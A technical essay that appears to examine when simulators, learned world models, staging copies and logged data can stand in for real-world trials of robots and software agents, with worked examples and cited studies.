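A simulator fitted to past records can be accurate about everything the system usually does and wrong about the one action in question. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a store that keeps its old order size and sells out, so it doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand has grown since the simulator was built, refitting it to these sales may never correct its estimate for the larger order.

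Parikh and colleagues prove that trying other actions can't improve on the simulator's recommended policy while the simulator is still correct. But if a change affects only actions the policy never takes, the system's own records can't reveal it until somebody departs from the policy. Suppose the retailer wants a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detects a real change at least 80% of the time. If nothing has changed, the test will cost on average at least 75% of what one wrong order costs.

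This result covers only what one can learn from the system's own records. A developer can cite it to argue that only a real trial could have shown whether the simulator was out of date, but people may already know. For example, if the shop assistants have been turning customers away all month, the retailer can find out by asking them.

### How small errors add up

If a simulator has been shown to be nearly right at every step, the simulation lemma is the standard way to determine how far to trust it over a long run. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to earlier work on exploration by Kearns and Singh.

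The lemma measures error by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the total variation between the simulator's distribution over next states and the real one is at most $e$ for every current state and action. Suppose also that the agent runs for $H$ steps, that it receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and that the simulator gives the correct rewards.

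Now imagine the real and the simulated system running side by side, with the same policy and the same starting state. Their predictions for the next state overlap in all but $e$ of the probability, so one can pair the two runs in such a way that they separate at any given step with a probability of at most $e$. After $t$ steps, the chance that they have separated is at most $te$. As long as they are together, their rewards are the same. Once they have separated, their rewards differ by at most 1. The expected rewards after $t$ steps therefore differ by at most $te$. The agent collects its first reward before anything can go wrong, so the total difference is at most

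$$0 + e + 2e + \dots + (H-1)e = \frac{eH(H-1)}{2}.$$

The same argument works for any event, such as a crash during the run. If the two runs never separate, the crash happens in both or in neither. Its probability in reality therefore differs from its probability in the simulator by at most $eH$.

With $H = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, the simulated return is off by at most 4.95 out of a possible 100, which may be good enough for many purposes. But the probability of a crash can be off by 10 percentage points, so even if the simulated agent never crashes in a million runs, this guarantee alone doesn't show that the real probability is below 10%.

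Lobel and Parr show that the usual bound is too pessimistic for long runs, because it counts the same probability as lost more than once. Two runs that have already separated can't separate again, so the chance that they have done so after $H$ steps is at most $1-(1-e)^H$. For $e = 0.001$, the bounds are:

| Steps | Error in return, usual bound | Error in an event's probability, usual bound | Error in an event's probability, sharper bound |
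|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 out of 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 4.95 out of 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 499.5 out of 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% |

The sharper bound barely helps at 100 steps, and Lobel and Parr prove that their version for returns can't be improved without more assumptions. Their proof uses two systems, each with a good state and a bad state. In the first, the agent stays in the good state forever. In the second, it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into the bad state. If the first system is the simulator and the second is reality, the simulator leaves out an irreversible accident. So the worst case for the lemma is the kind of harm that the necessity test is mainly about.

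Certifying that a crash is rarer than 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps would require $e$ to be below one in a million. Confirming this by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million real steps without the missing event occurring.

The bound describes the worst case, but a simulator can be much more reliable for a particular question. If the owner knows that the warehouse simulator's errors all concern the office heating, they don't matter for questions about the fish. A developer who wants to rely on a simulated pass therefore needs to explain where the errors are and why they can't cause the harm in question, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show either.

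### Domain randomisation

When engineers are uncertain about parameters such as friction, weight and lighting, they often use domain randomisation. They draw new values for each run from a chosen range and train or test the agent across all of them, instead of relying on a single best guess.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, a policy trained in a simulator can transfer to reality without any real-world training. The paper treats the simulator as a set of models, each with different values for the unknown parameters. It also shows the importance of memory. A robot that remembers how the floor responded to its first few steps can adjust to a slippery one, while a robot without memory has to walk in a way that is tolerable on every floor.

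The guarantee gets weaker as the range gets wider. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that the bound on the gap grows as $N^3 \log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling the number makes the bound more than eight times as large. It studies an alternative that uses recorded data from the real system to concentrate on plausible values. *State Revisit and Re-explore* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that people usually have to choose the ranges by hand, which can lead to unstable training or overcautious policies.

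Randomisation also can't add a factor that all the candidate simulators leave out. The warehouse owner could vary the insulation, the weather and the amount of fish over ten thousand runs, and no run would include the door that staff prop open at lunch.

But the failures in a randomised test can show what to measure. If the new temperature is unsafe only when the insulation is thinner than 8 centimetres, the owner can settle the question by measuring the insulation instead of running a real trial.

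### Learning where to explore

A simulator that gives the wrong answer can still make the real trial shorter. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this first with a kind of combination lock, in which the agent must choose the right action at every step to reach the reward. The simulator matches reality until the last step, where it wrongly shows that the correct combination doesn't reach the reward. The best policy in the simulator therefore takes a different path from the start, and an agent that copies it on the real lock never gets close to the reward. Adding random variation hardly helps, because with two actions at each step, an agent that picked at random would get the first 19 steps right about once in half a million attempts.

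Wagenmaker and colleagues instead use the simulator to train a set of policies that reach as many different situations as possible. These policies can reach the last step of the real lock because the simulator is accurate up to that point, and the agent then discovers what the last step really does. This works because exploring usually takes less precision than completing a task.

Wagenmaker and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot arm that had to push a puck from the centre of a table to the edge. A policy that succeeded in simulation failed on the real table, even though they had randomised the simulated friction. It still failed in all six runs after further training on the real arm. They also trained 15 exploration policies in the simulator and used them to collect data on the real arm. With that data, the arm learned the task in all six runs.

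Six runs of one task is a small test, but the difference is large and a proof supports it. The proof requires the simulator's error to be below a threshold, which does not get stricter if the developer wants a better final policy. The proof also gives a number of real attempts that is guaranteed to be enough, but that number grows with the sixteenth power of the number of steps, so it is not a practical estimate of how many a developer would need.

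Under the necessity test, a developer therefore can't justify a long real trial by showing only that simulated policies fail to transfer. The developer also has to show that the simulator couldn't have narrowed down what to try. Point 3 of the Nuremberg Code similarly requires experiments on humans to be based on the results of animal experiments. Exploration policies still need a safe place to explore. A puck that goes the wrong way does no damage, but a policy trained to reach as many different situations as possible would be unsafe to run in a frozen-food warehouse.

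### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A small number of real runs can also show how far to trust a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by pairing them. They run the robot in some real situations, recreate the same situations in the simulator, and use the average difference to correct the rest of the simulated results:

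$$\text{estimate} = \text{average of all simulated scores} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) over the pairs}.$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of all simulated runs. In the paired situations, it succeeds 92% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. Subtracting this 12-point gap gives a corrected estimate of $90 - 12 = 78\%$. The method also gives a margin of error that is valid however bad the simulator is, provided the paired situations are a random sample of the situations of interest.

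Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on picking up toy kitchen items and other objects. For one policy, they used 60 real objects with matching simulations and up to 700 further simulated objects. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. Combining them gave a 90% confidence interval 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 from the real tests alone. Using the simulator reduced the number of real tests needed for the same precision by over 25%. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they tested that policy only from starting positions where it usually succeeded, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

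Once there are enough simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired differences, and only more real runs or a better simulator can reduce it. The method helps only if those differences vary less than the real scores do, which a developer can check on the pairs before running a large simulation.

A saving of a fifth to a quarter is useful but modest, and it applies to average performance. An accident that happens in 1% of runs has a 55% chance of never appearing in 60 real runs, and the correction can't account for an accident that nobody has seen. The paired runs are also real-world trials, so they need their own justification if they could harm someone.

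### Sandboxes, staging copies and dry runs

Software agents have their own kinds of simulator. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can act without affecting anything outside it. A staging copy is a duplicate of a live system, made so that developers can test a change before releasing it. In a dry run, a command lists what it would do without doing it.

Test copies of software can be much better than a physics simulator, because a copy can run exactly the same program as the live system. For a question about that program's logic, the error $e$ may be zero. If a script crashes on every date in February in the staging copy, it will crash on those dates in the live system too. This exactness is lost if a language model imitates the software instead of running it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) checks such imitations against running software, and notes that environments with implicit rules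 need separate validation.

When a staging copy differs from the live system, the difference is usually in what surrounds the program. Suppose an agent wants to find out whether it can safely delete a storage volume labelled "old-test". It deletes the volume in the staging copy and everything keeps working. But on the live system, the payroll department also keeps its backups on that volume. The staging copy includes only the one application, so the test can't show that deleting the shared volume would destroy those backups.

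A staging copy can also differ from the live system in its permissions and data. The agent's password for the copy may work only on test data, while its live password lets it delete anything. If the agent tries a careless command in the copy and the system refuses it, the agent might learn that careless commands do no harm. A copy with 500 invented customers also won't contain the two real customers with the same name and birthday whose accounts the agent is about to merge.

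A dry run is good at showing which files a command would delete, because it reads the live system without changing it, but it can't show whether anybody needs those files. Its results can also go out of date if somebody saves a new file in the folder before the real command runs.

Test environments also tend to leave out other real-world complications. Liu and colleagues list delayed and incomplete replies, tools with overlapping functions, and usage fees that the agent can't see. An agent that has only ever had immediate replies may respond to a delay by sending a payment again. They also report that GPT-5's error rate in calling software tools rose from 13.5% for requests in English to 28.5% for requests in Chinese, while Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Typically, the agent understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software accepted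 only English. Newer models may do better, but a test written entirely in English wouldn't reveal the problem in any of them.

Many of these differences are easy to find without a trial. Before relying on a staging copy, a developer can compare its permissions with those of the live system, list what the live system shares with others, and look for kinds of data that the copy lacks. The developer should also confirm that the copy isn't connected to a live system by mistake, because testing on a connected copy would be a real-world trial that nobody had decided to run.

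### Simulated failures and simulated passes

A failure in simulation is usually a good reason not to run a real trial, but a pass rarely settles whether one is needed. In the warehouse example, the simulator flagging a setting was enough reason to skip the real trial, even though two out of three flagged settings are safe. When a setting passed, the owner still did better to try it in one room before adopting it.

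The simulation lemma gives a similar result. Suppose the simulator's estimate of the probability of a crash could be off by up to 10 percentage points. If the agent crashes in 30% of simulated runs, the real probability is at least 20%, which is enough to call off most trials. If it never crashes in simulation, the real probability could still be as high as 10%. People accept only risks close to zero, so an error of that size is too large to show that a trial is safe enough.

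A simulated failure also gives the developer something to investigate. If the simulated fish thaws because the compressor doesn't restart, the developer can check whether the real compressor has the same fault. Sometimes the fault exists only in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simplified contact models that produce forces and unstable grips with no real counterpart. A developer may disregard a failure caused by such an error, but needs to show that this was the cause before the trial. A developer who assumed that the simulator was wrong and went ahead has ignored evidence they already had.

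Sometimes a pass in a simulator or test copy is enough. It may settle a question about program logic if the copy is exact, or a question where the simulator is known to be harsher than reality. It may also be enough when little is at stake, as when only an old dishcloth is at risk. Otherwise, the value of a pass depends on whether the simulator could have shown the failure. A good way to check is to simulate a known fault, such as a freezer door left open overnight, and see whether the simulated fish thaws.

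## What a learned world model can settle

A world model is a simulator that learns its rules from data, whereas engineers write an ordinary simulator's rules by hand. Developers train a neural network on recordings of situations, actions and results until it predicts what follows from each action. This lets them simulate things that are very hard to describe in equations, such as a rope or a heap of crumbs.

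The recordings also limit what the model can predict. Suppose the warehouse owner trains a world model on ten years of records, in which the temperature always stayed between minus 22 and minus 18 degrees and no fish spoiled. If the owner asks about minus 10, the model will produce an answer that looks just like its answer for minus 20. But no record constrains that answer, so the model extrapolates. Since no fish spoiled in the records, the simplest extrapolation is that fish won't spoil at minus 10 either.

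Many recent world models start from a video generator that has already learned from a huge collection of other videos, a stage called pretraining. Those videos probably include plenty of melting ice, so the model may correctly show a warm freezer dripping. But they almost certainly don't include anything about how long the fish in this particular freezer stays safe to eat.

### Running a policy inside the model

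In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) train their model in two stages. They first train one network to compress each camera image into a small array of numbers and to turn the array back into an image. They then freeze that network and train another to predict the next array from the recent arrays and the robot's actions. For each task, they recorded about 600 episodes of a real robot playing with the objects, which took one person around six hours.

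Running a policy inside such a model takes five steps:

1. The model receives a real image of the starting scene.
2. The policy looks at the image and chooses an action.
3. The model generates the image that it predicts will follow.
4. The policy receives the generated image as if it came from a camera, and chooses again.
5. When the episode ends, a person or another AI model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

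After the first step, the model predicts from its own output, so its errors can build up as the simulation lemma describes. Wang and colleagues prepare their model for this by adding a little noise to the earlier images during training. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, train theirs partly on images it generated. They also include real recordings, because a model trained only on its own images becomes worse at following the robot's actions.

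The software around the model can introduce errors too. Jeon and colleagues calculate the robot's joint positions by adding up the policy's commands. A real arm may stop when it hits a table or a person, but the calculated positions keep changing as commanded.

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained 324,000 short generated segments into full episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each and asked people to compare them with real ones. They conclude that a model's value for testing policies depends mainly on whether it keeps following the robot's actions over a long run, and much less on how realistic it looks from moment to moment.

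### Actions outside the recordings

Robot recordings are mostly successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few examples of a gripper closing on nothing. As a result, the model can generate video in which the gripper misses an object but the object rises with it anyway, as *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes.

They tested this by taking recorded movements and changing where the robot's hand ended up. At that point, their model had learned only from recordings. On recorded actions it hadn't seen in training, its videos matched the real ones more closely than those of four other models. On the altered actions, human judges found physically implausible interactions in 77 of its 160 videos. GE-Sim 2.0, one of the other four models, matched the recordings less well but had such defects in only 12 videos. Accuracy on recorded actions was therefore a poor guide to accuracy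 on new ones, and a developer who reports only the first hasn't shown that the model can replace a real trial of a new action.

Li and colleagues then reduced the defects from 77 to 10 without new robot data. They had people mark the defects in thousands of generated videos, trained a second model to recognise them, and used its scores to correct the world model. This teaches the world model to avoid impossible results, which is easier than choosing correctly between two possible ones. For example, a video of a wet bottle slipping from a loose grip and a video of it staying put may both look possible.

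A learned world model can also miss changes that happen out of sight. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ice cube that melts while hidden from the camera. A model that remembers only what it last saw will show the cube still frozen when it comes back into view. A world model of the warehouse could likewise show a pallet of fish as frozen after it has thawed out of view.

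### Ranking policies and knowing how often they fail

Most studies of world models test whether the models rank policies correctly, and the results are good. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. They ran eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated video and on the real robot, in eight-second episodes. The world model ranked the versions accurately. They also edited the starting images to add new backgrounds, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, then recreated those scenes in reality. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and soft toys the least. The study took more than 1,600 real trials.

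Jeon and colleagues compared their model with a leaderboard of real robot tests. They generated 4,186 videos from the first camera images of the real episodes and had the language model GPT-4o score the robot's progress in each from 0 to 5. Across eight policies, the linear correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989.

This figure depends on the scoring. If the world model spoils an attempt, for instance by making the object vanish, the policy can still earn 3 or 4 points for having reached it. That scoring is sensible for comparing policies, but an average score of 3.5 doesn't measure how often the robot fails. When Jeon and colleagues counted successes instead, the correlation was 0.901. With only eight policies, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.98.

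They also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility, and still found a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. But the leaderboard measures how the policies did in the original settings, and no robot was tested in a mine. A model that changed only how the scene looked would give much the same result.

A world model's estimates can correlate perfectly with real results and still be seriously wrong, because correlation doesn't change when every estimate is off by the same amount. Suppose three policies really fail in 11%, 15% and 30% of attempts, and the world model's estimates are 1%, 5% and 20%. The order is right and the correlation is exactly 1. But if each failure ruins food worth 400, the expected harm from one attempt with the best policy is 44, while the model's estimate is 4. The necessity test counts expected harm, so the judge needs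 the failure rate itself, not just the order of the policies.

In real studies, world models have misestimated success rates in both directions. Success rates in the Veo videos were lower than in reality. Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of policy on four tasks, from 20 starting positions per task that resembled the training data. Scores in the model correlated strongly with scores on the real robot, but on three of the tasks the model's scores were slightly higher. A judge therefore can't apply a standard correction, and has to ask how far off the particular model was for that kind of task.

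Li and colleagues come closest to measuring what a verdict about harm requires. They took 240 episodes in which four policies attempted three tasks, and had two world models predict each episode from its starting image and the robot's full sequence of actions. The true results came from a physics simulator, so the study tested the world models against another simulator, not the real world. The policies also never had to react to generated images, which probably made prediction easier for the world models.

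| | Ctrl-World, an earlier model | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successful episodes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Average error in a policy's success rate on one task | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Error in the overall success rate | 5.4 points too high | 0.4 points too high |

DreamTrue's overall success rate was almost exactly right, but mostly because the failures it missed and the failures it invented cancelled out. They would not cancel out for a safer policy. Suppose DreamTrue made errors at the same rates on a policy that really fails in 1% of attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it would show about 9 of the 10 real failures and about 113 failures that never happened, for an apparent failure rate of 12%. For a policy that really fails in 5% of attempts, the apparent rate would be 15%. Given enough attempts, the model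 would still rank the two policies correctly, but neither figure would help in deciding whether a trial was safe enough.

Rare accidents make this harder because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a generator can show a pedestrian stepping in front of a car without giving a reliable probability that one will. The model will produce a hundred videos of collisions if a developer asks for them, so the number of videos doesn't indicate how common collisions are. Some newer benchmarks generate many futures from the same starting point and compare the frequency of each outcome with its known probability. According to Wu and colleagues, nobody has yet extended such tests from simple outcomes to long sequences of actions.

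### Finding dangers in video

A world model can reveal that a danger exists without giving its probability. Choromanski and colleagues used a world model to look for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards into images of the robot's table. They kept only scenes where the safety of an instruction depended on how the robot carried it out. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was nearby, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

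After such a video, nobody needs a trial with a real hand to learn that this policy is unsafe near people. The prop test costs little, hurts nobody, and checks whether the video was wrong. A high success rate isn't enough to show that a policy is safe, since a robot can close the laptop as instructed and still break the screen.

But the published examples are dangers that the model found, and they don't show how many it missed. A search that finds no dangers is therefore only weak evidence of safety, like any other simulated pass. Choromanski and colleagues also report that their model sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere and that it handles contact poorly, particularly with small objects. That limits its use for checking safety, because many of the most serious accidents happen on contact.

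### Optimising against the model's errors

A world model is less reliable for searching for the best action than for checking an action already chosen. Suppose an agent compares 100 actions, each actually worth 50, using a model whose estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The action that looks best will appear to be worth about 75 on average. With 10,000 actions, that figure rises to about 88, although the chosen action is still worth 50.

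Training a policy inside the model is a search of this kind, and it will find systematic errors. If objects in the model rise with the gripper even when it misses them, a policy can get full marks by closing its gripper beside the object, but it will then fail on a real table. As with any simulator, passing a test in the model used for training is weak evidence that the policy will work on a real robot. Passing in a second model that learned from the same successful demonstrations is also weak evidence.

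A world model can also rank policies in the wrong order. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model undervalued the kinds of action in its training data and overvalued unfamiliar ones. The ranking survived in their tests, but a larger error of the same kind could reverse it. Suppose a familiar policy succeeds 80% of the time and the model puts it at 70%, while a new policy succeeds 65% of the time and the model puts it at 75%. A developer would then pick the worse policy, which scored too high because the training data didn't include actions like its own.

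A world model's good record on earlier policies is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate for a policy that behaves differently. Ma and colleagues kept their test episodes out of the training data, but the policy runs in their dataset all came from versions of one policy, GigaBrain. Success on such a test shows that a model can handle new episodes of familiar behaviour, but an exploring agent is usually looking for unfamiliar behaviour.

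### Predicting the result of a click

Language-model agents can use the same idea without video. Before acting on a website or in a program, the agent lists a few possible actions and has a language model describe what each would do. It then compares the descriptions and takes the most promising action. This is quick and, unlike using a staging copy, requires no access to the software.

It is also much weaker evidence than a staging copy, because the language model predicts from whatever it has read about similar programs. On most airline sites, a button marked "Change flight" opens a form. If one airline's button releases the customer's current seat before opening the form, the model will probably still predict only the form. It might also correctly predict that deleting the volume labelled "old-test" will free disk space, but miss that this would delete the payroll backups too, because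 nothing on the screen mentions them.

Overall accuracy is misleading for such predictions, because most clicks are harmless. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 actions can't be undone. A predictor that labels every action harmless is right 99% of the time and prevents nothing. Another catches 9 of the 10 but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest, so it is right only 95% of the time. An agent using it stops to check about 59 actions and lets one harmful action through. For the necessity test, the judge should check what share of irreversible actions the predictor misses.

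The agent can partly check its world model as it works by writing down each prediction and comparing it with what happened. But if it has never deleted anything, a perfect record of predicting which page will open next doesn't show that it can predict the result of a deletion. When a prediction leaves any doubt about whether an action can be undone, the agent should look for better evidence, such as a dry run or the manual, before trying it.

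### When the model can replace a trial

A world model can replace a real trial if its predictions have been accurate on the same kind of question before, for similar actions, and its remaining errors are too small to change the decision. Choosing between similar policies often meets this condition. Jeon and colleagues needed about 100 hours on a single graphics processor to test all eight policies. If a developer has a model that ranks such policies well, they don't need to run the clearly worse ones on a real robot around people. The best policy may still need a real trial, because it could outperform the other seven and still be unsafe.

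For a question about harm, the developer also has to show that the model would have revealed the harm, which takes examples in which the harm really occurred. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than one failure in ten, the developer would need about 29 independent real failures, and the model would have to catch every one. Such examples are easy to produce for dropped toys. For injuries, they have to come from old accident records or tests with props. If neither exists, the developer can't use the model to show that the risk is already known and a trial is therefore unnecessary.

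In that case the model's predictions should guide the design of the trial, including which policies to leave out, which hazards to remove from the table and where to put an extra camera. Gathering the training data can also be dangerous. Wang and colleagues could let a robot play freely because the worst it could do was knock over a mug, but a warehouse owner who let the temperature vary to train a world model would already be running the dangerous trial.

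The owner's existing model can't establish what would happen at minus 10. Its predictions may be more accurate at minus 17, just outside the recorded range. If the owner has a good reason to try minus 17 in one room, they can compare the model's prediction with the thermometer reading, and a mismatch would be a reason to stop well before minus 10.

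## What logged data can and cannot show

A developer can also skip the world model and estimate the answer directly from logged data, which are records of past situations, the actions taken and the results. The logging policy is the one that produced those actions, and the target policy is the one the developer wants to judge. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under a different policy to estimate how well the target policy would do.

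Logged data come from the real world, so nobody has to guess physical details such as the friction of a floor. But they contain only the results of choices that somebody made. Before accepting an answer from a log, a judge should check first whether anybody took the action in comparable situations, then whether the people who took it knew something the log leaves out, and finally whether conditions have changed. If nobody took the action, the other two checks are unnecessary.

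### Actions missing from the log

Coverage is the extent to which a log contains the situations the target policy would encounter and the actions it would take in them. The warehouse's ten years of records have no coverage at minus 10 degrees. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014) prove in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* that no statistical method can make up for such a lack of coverage.

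To see their argument, suppose the target policy would choose minus 10 on half of all nights, and a night is worth between 0 and 100 to the owner. Two warehouses behave identically at every temperature in the log, but a night at minus 10 is worth 100 in the first and 0 in the second. The target policy is then worth 50 more per night in the first warehouse. Both warehouses would have produced the same records, so any method gives the same estimate for both. That estimate must be wrong by at least 25 for one of them.

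In general, let $B$ be a set of actions, $\pi(B)$ the probability that the target policy picks one of them, $R$ the highest possible average reward, and $p$ the chance that the log contains none of them. Then for any estimator there is a possible world in which its expected squared error is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,R^2\,\pi(B)^2\,p.$$

If the logging policy never takes an action, the log will contain no record of it, however long the log is. Rare actions can also be missing. An action that the logging policy takes once in 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 records. If the target policy always takes an action that makes up 1% of the log, 10,000 records provide only about as much information about that policy as 100 direct tries.

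Further assumptions can make up for missing data by ruling out some of the imaginary warehouses. For example, fish presumably spoils at least as fast at minus 10 as at minus 15. If a neighbouring warehouse has records of fish spoiling at minus 15, that assumption is enough to reject minus 10 without trying it. But the assumption comes from food science, not from the log, so a developer who relies on such an assumption should state it and give its source.

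### Long sequences of actions

A log can contain every individual action many times and still have almost no coverage of a policy. Suppose a lock has 30 switches, each with two positions. The logging policy sets every switch at random, and the log records only whether the lock opened. Each position of each switch appears in about half of the attempts, so coverage looks perfect when each switch is checked separately. But any particular combination of all 30 positions has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in a given attempt.

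The target policy enters one particular combination. There are $2^{30}$ combinations, just over a billion, so a log of a million attempts has about one chance in a thousand of containing it. If the combination is missing, a lock that opens only to that combination and a lock that never opens would produce the same log. The proof above then applies with the whole combination as the action. Ten more switches multiply the number of attempts needed by about a thousand, so the data needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

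The problem arises because the result comes only at the end and depends on all the switches together. If a lamp lit up beside each correctly set switch, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination. A judge should therefore check both how often each action appears in the log and how soon the log shows its effect.

Theorists measure this kind of coverage with the concentrability coefficient, roughly the largest factor by which any situation would be more common under the target policy than it is in the log. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of the theory, a large coefficient raises the number of records needed, even if the problem is otherwise simple. If the coefficient is infinite, reliably learning a better policy from the log requires further assumptions.

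The more treatment decisions a medical record contains, the less likely it is to match a new policy throughout. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. They trained a policy that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours, then looked for patients whose doctors' decisions had happened to match it throughout. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients qualified. These patients were also unrepresentative, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients from start to finish.

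### Hidden confounding

Suppose doctors give a risky dose only to patients who look robust, and 95% of them survive. Frail patients get the standard dose, and 75% survive. The log doesn't record frailty, so the risky dose appears to be 20 percentage points better, and an agent might recommend it for everyone.

But suppose frail patients would survive the risky dose only 60% of the time. Giving it to everyone would then yield

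$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 77.5\%.$$

Under the doctors' existing practice, 85% survive. Following the log would therefore cost seven or eight lives in every hundred patients.

This is hidden confounding, in which a factor missing from the log influences both the choice of action and its result. If the log recorded frailty, the developer would see that no frail patient received the risky dose, so the log lacks coverage for those patients. Leaving frailty out hides this gap. A larger log doesn't help, because data from a million patients would only make the 95% figure more precise.

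The same problem arises in computer systems. Suppose an administrator phoned the owner before deleting each of 500 old storage volumes, and nobody complained. If the log records the deletions but not the calls, an agent may learn from it that deleting old volumes is safe. It would then delete the volume called "old-test" without phoning anybody.

Gottesman and colleagues point out that statistics alone can't establish that a log contains every confounder, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether it does. A recorded factor can also get lost in processing. The team sorted patients into 100 groups with similar measurements and learned a treatment for each group, then repeated this with different random starting points for the sorting. The new recommendations agreed with the original ones only 26% of the time.

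### How strong the hidden factor would have to be

A developer who can't rule out confounding can still calculate how much it would take to overturn the conclusion. Without any assumptions, frail patients' survival rate on the risky dose could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall survival rate if everyone got that dose could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. That range is too wide to be useful.

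A sensitivity bound narrows the range by limiting how much the two groups can differ. At 95% survival, the odds are 19 survivors to each death. If the patients who didn't get the risky dose would have had lower odds on it, by at most a factor of $G$, their survival on it would have been at least $19/(19+G)$.

| Largest factor assumed | Lowest survival if everyone gets the risky dose |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden difference) | 95% |
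| 2 | 92.7% |
| 6.3 | 85%, the same as existing practice |
| 12.7 | 77.5% |
| No limit | 47.5% |

The recommendation to give everyone the risky dose therefore holds unless the odds differ by more than a factor of about 6.3. The log can't show whether they do, but the doctors may well know how carefully they were choosing. In this example the true factor is 12.7, so a developer who assumed a limit of 2 would have reached the wrong answer even with a correct calculation.

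### Changed conditions

Even a log with good coverage and no confounding describes the past, and the conditions that produced it may differ from those in which someone uses it. This difference is called distribution shift, and the possible remedies depend on its cause.

A shift in population means different people or objects are now involved. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) gives the example of a vaccine that researchers first test on young, healthy people, although the elderly will also take it. The developer can give elderly people's records more weight if the log includes enough of them, but if it includes none, the problem is again one of coverage.

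A change in equipment is harder to correct for. When the warehouse owner replaces the compressor, the same command may have a different effect, and reweighting doesn't help because every record comes from the old machine. The effect of a command can also change over time without new equipment, as insulation ages or a supplier starts packing its fish differently.

The target policy can also cause a shift by itself, even if the world hasn't changed. Suppose that on warm nights frost melts onto the fans and freezes again. An agent that lets the temperature rise more often will encounter more iced-up fans than the old policy did. The log may still be enough if it contains some warm nights and some iced-up fans, because the developer can then work out how often one leads to the other and what happens next. Wang, Gao and Zha describe a way to estimate how much more often the target policy would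 visit each situation, but it requires the logging policy to have visited all of them at least occasionally.

The log can't show a change that happened after it ended. To find one, the developer has to check other sources, such as maintenance records or this week's temperatures under the old settings. Neither requires exploration, so the developer has little excuse for not checking them.

If the developer knows that something has changed but not by how much, they can calculate the worst result over a range of possible environments. Wang, Gao and Zha do this for all environments within a chosen distance of the recorded one. If the only problem is too few records, statistics can help choose that distance. But records of the old compressor can't show how much the new one differs from it, so someone has to justify the distance on other grounds.

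### Pessimism

An agent that learns from a log often has to choose between actions with very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one setting saved an average of 70 over 400 nights, with a margin of error of 3, and another saved an average of 85 over 4 nights, with a margin of error of 30. An agent that compares only the averages picks the second, though its higher average may well be due to four lucky nights.

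Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning means scoring each option by the low end of its plausible range. The first setting then scores 67 and the second 55, so the agent picks the first. The agent will sometimes miss a good option, but it is much less likely to choose a bad one that the data barely cover.

Pessimism is useful for the necessity test because it can often improve on the logging policy without any trial. But it doesn't show that the rejected setting is bad, and the owner may still want to know whether it is. Whether to run a real trial to find out then depends on the value of that information. Steier recommends that when coverage is poor, developers report a range instead of a single improved policy, and don't deploy anything until they can collect more data.

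Pessimism protects against having too few records but not against misleading ones. In the example of the risky dose, with records from a million patients, the low end of the range would be above 94.9%, and a pessimistic agent would still recommend the dose for everyone.

### The AI Clinician

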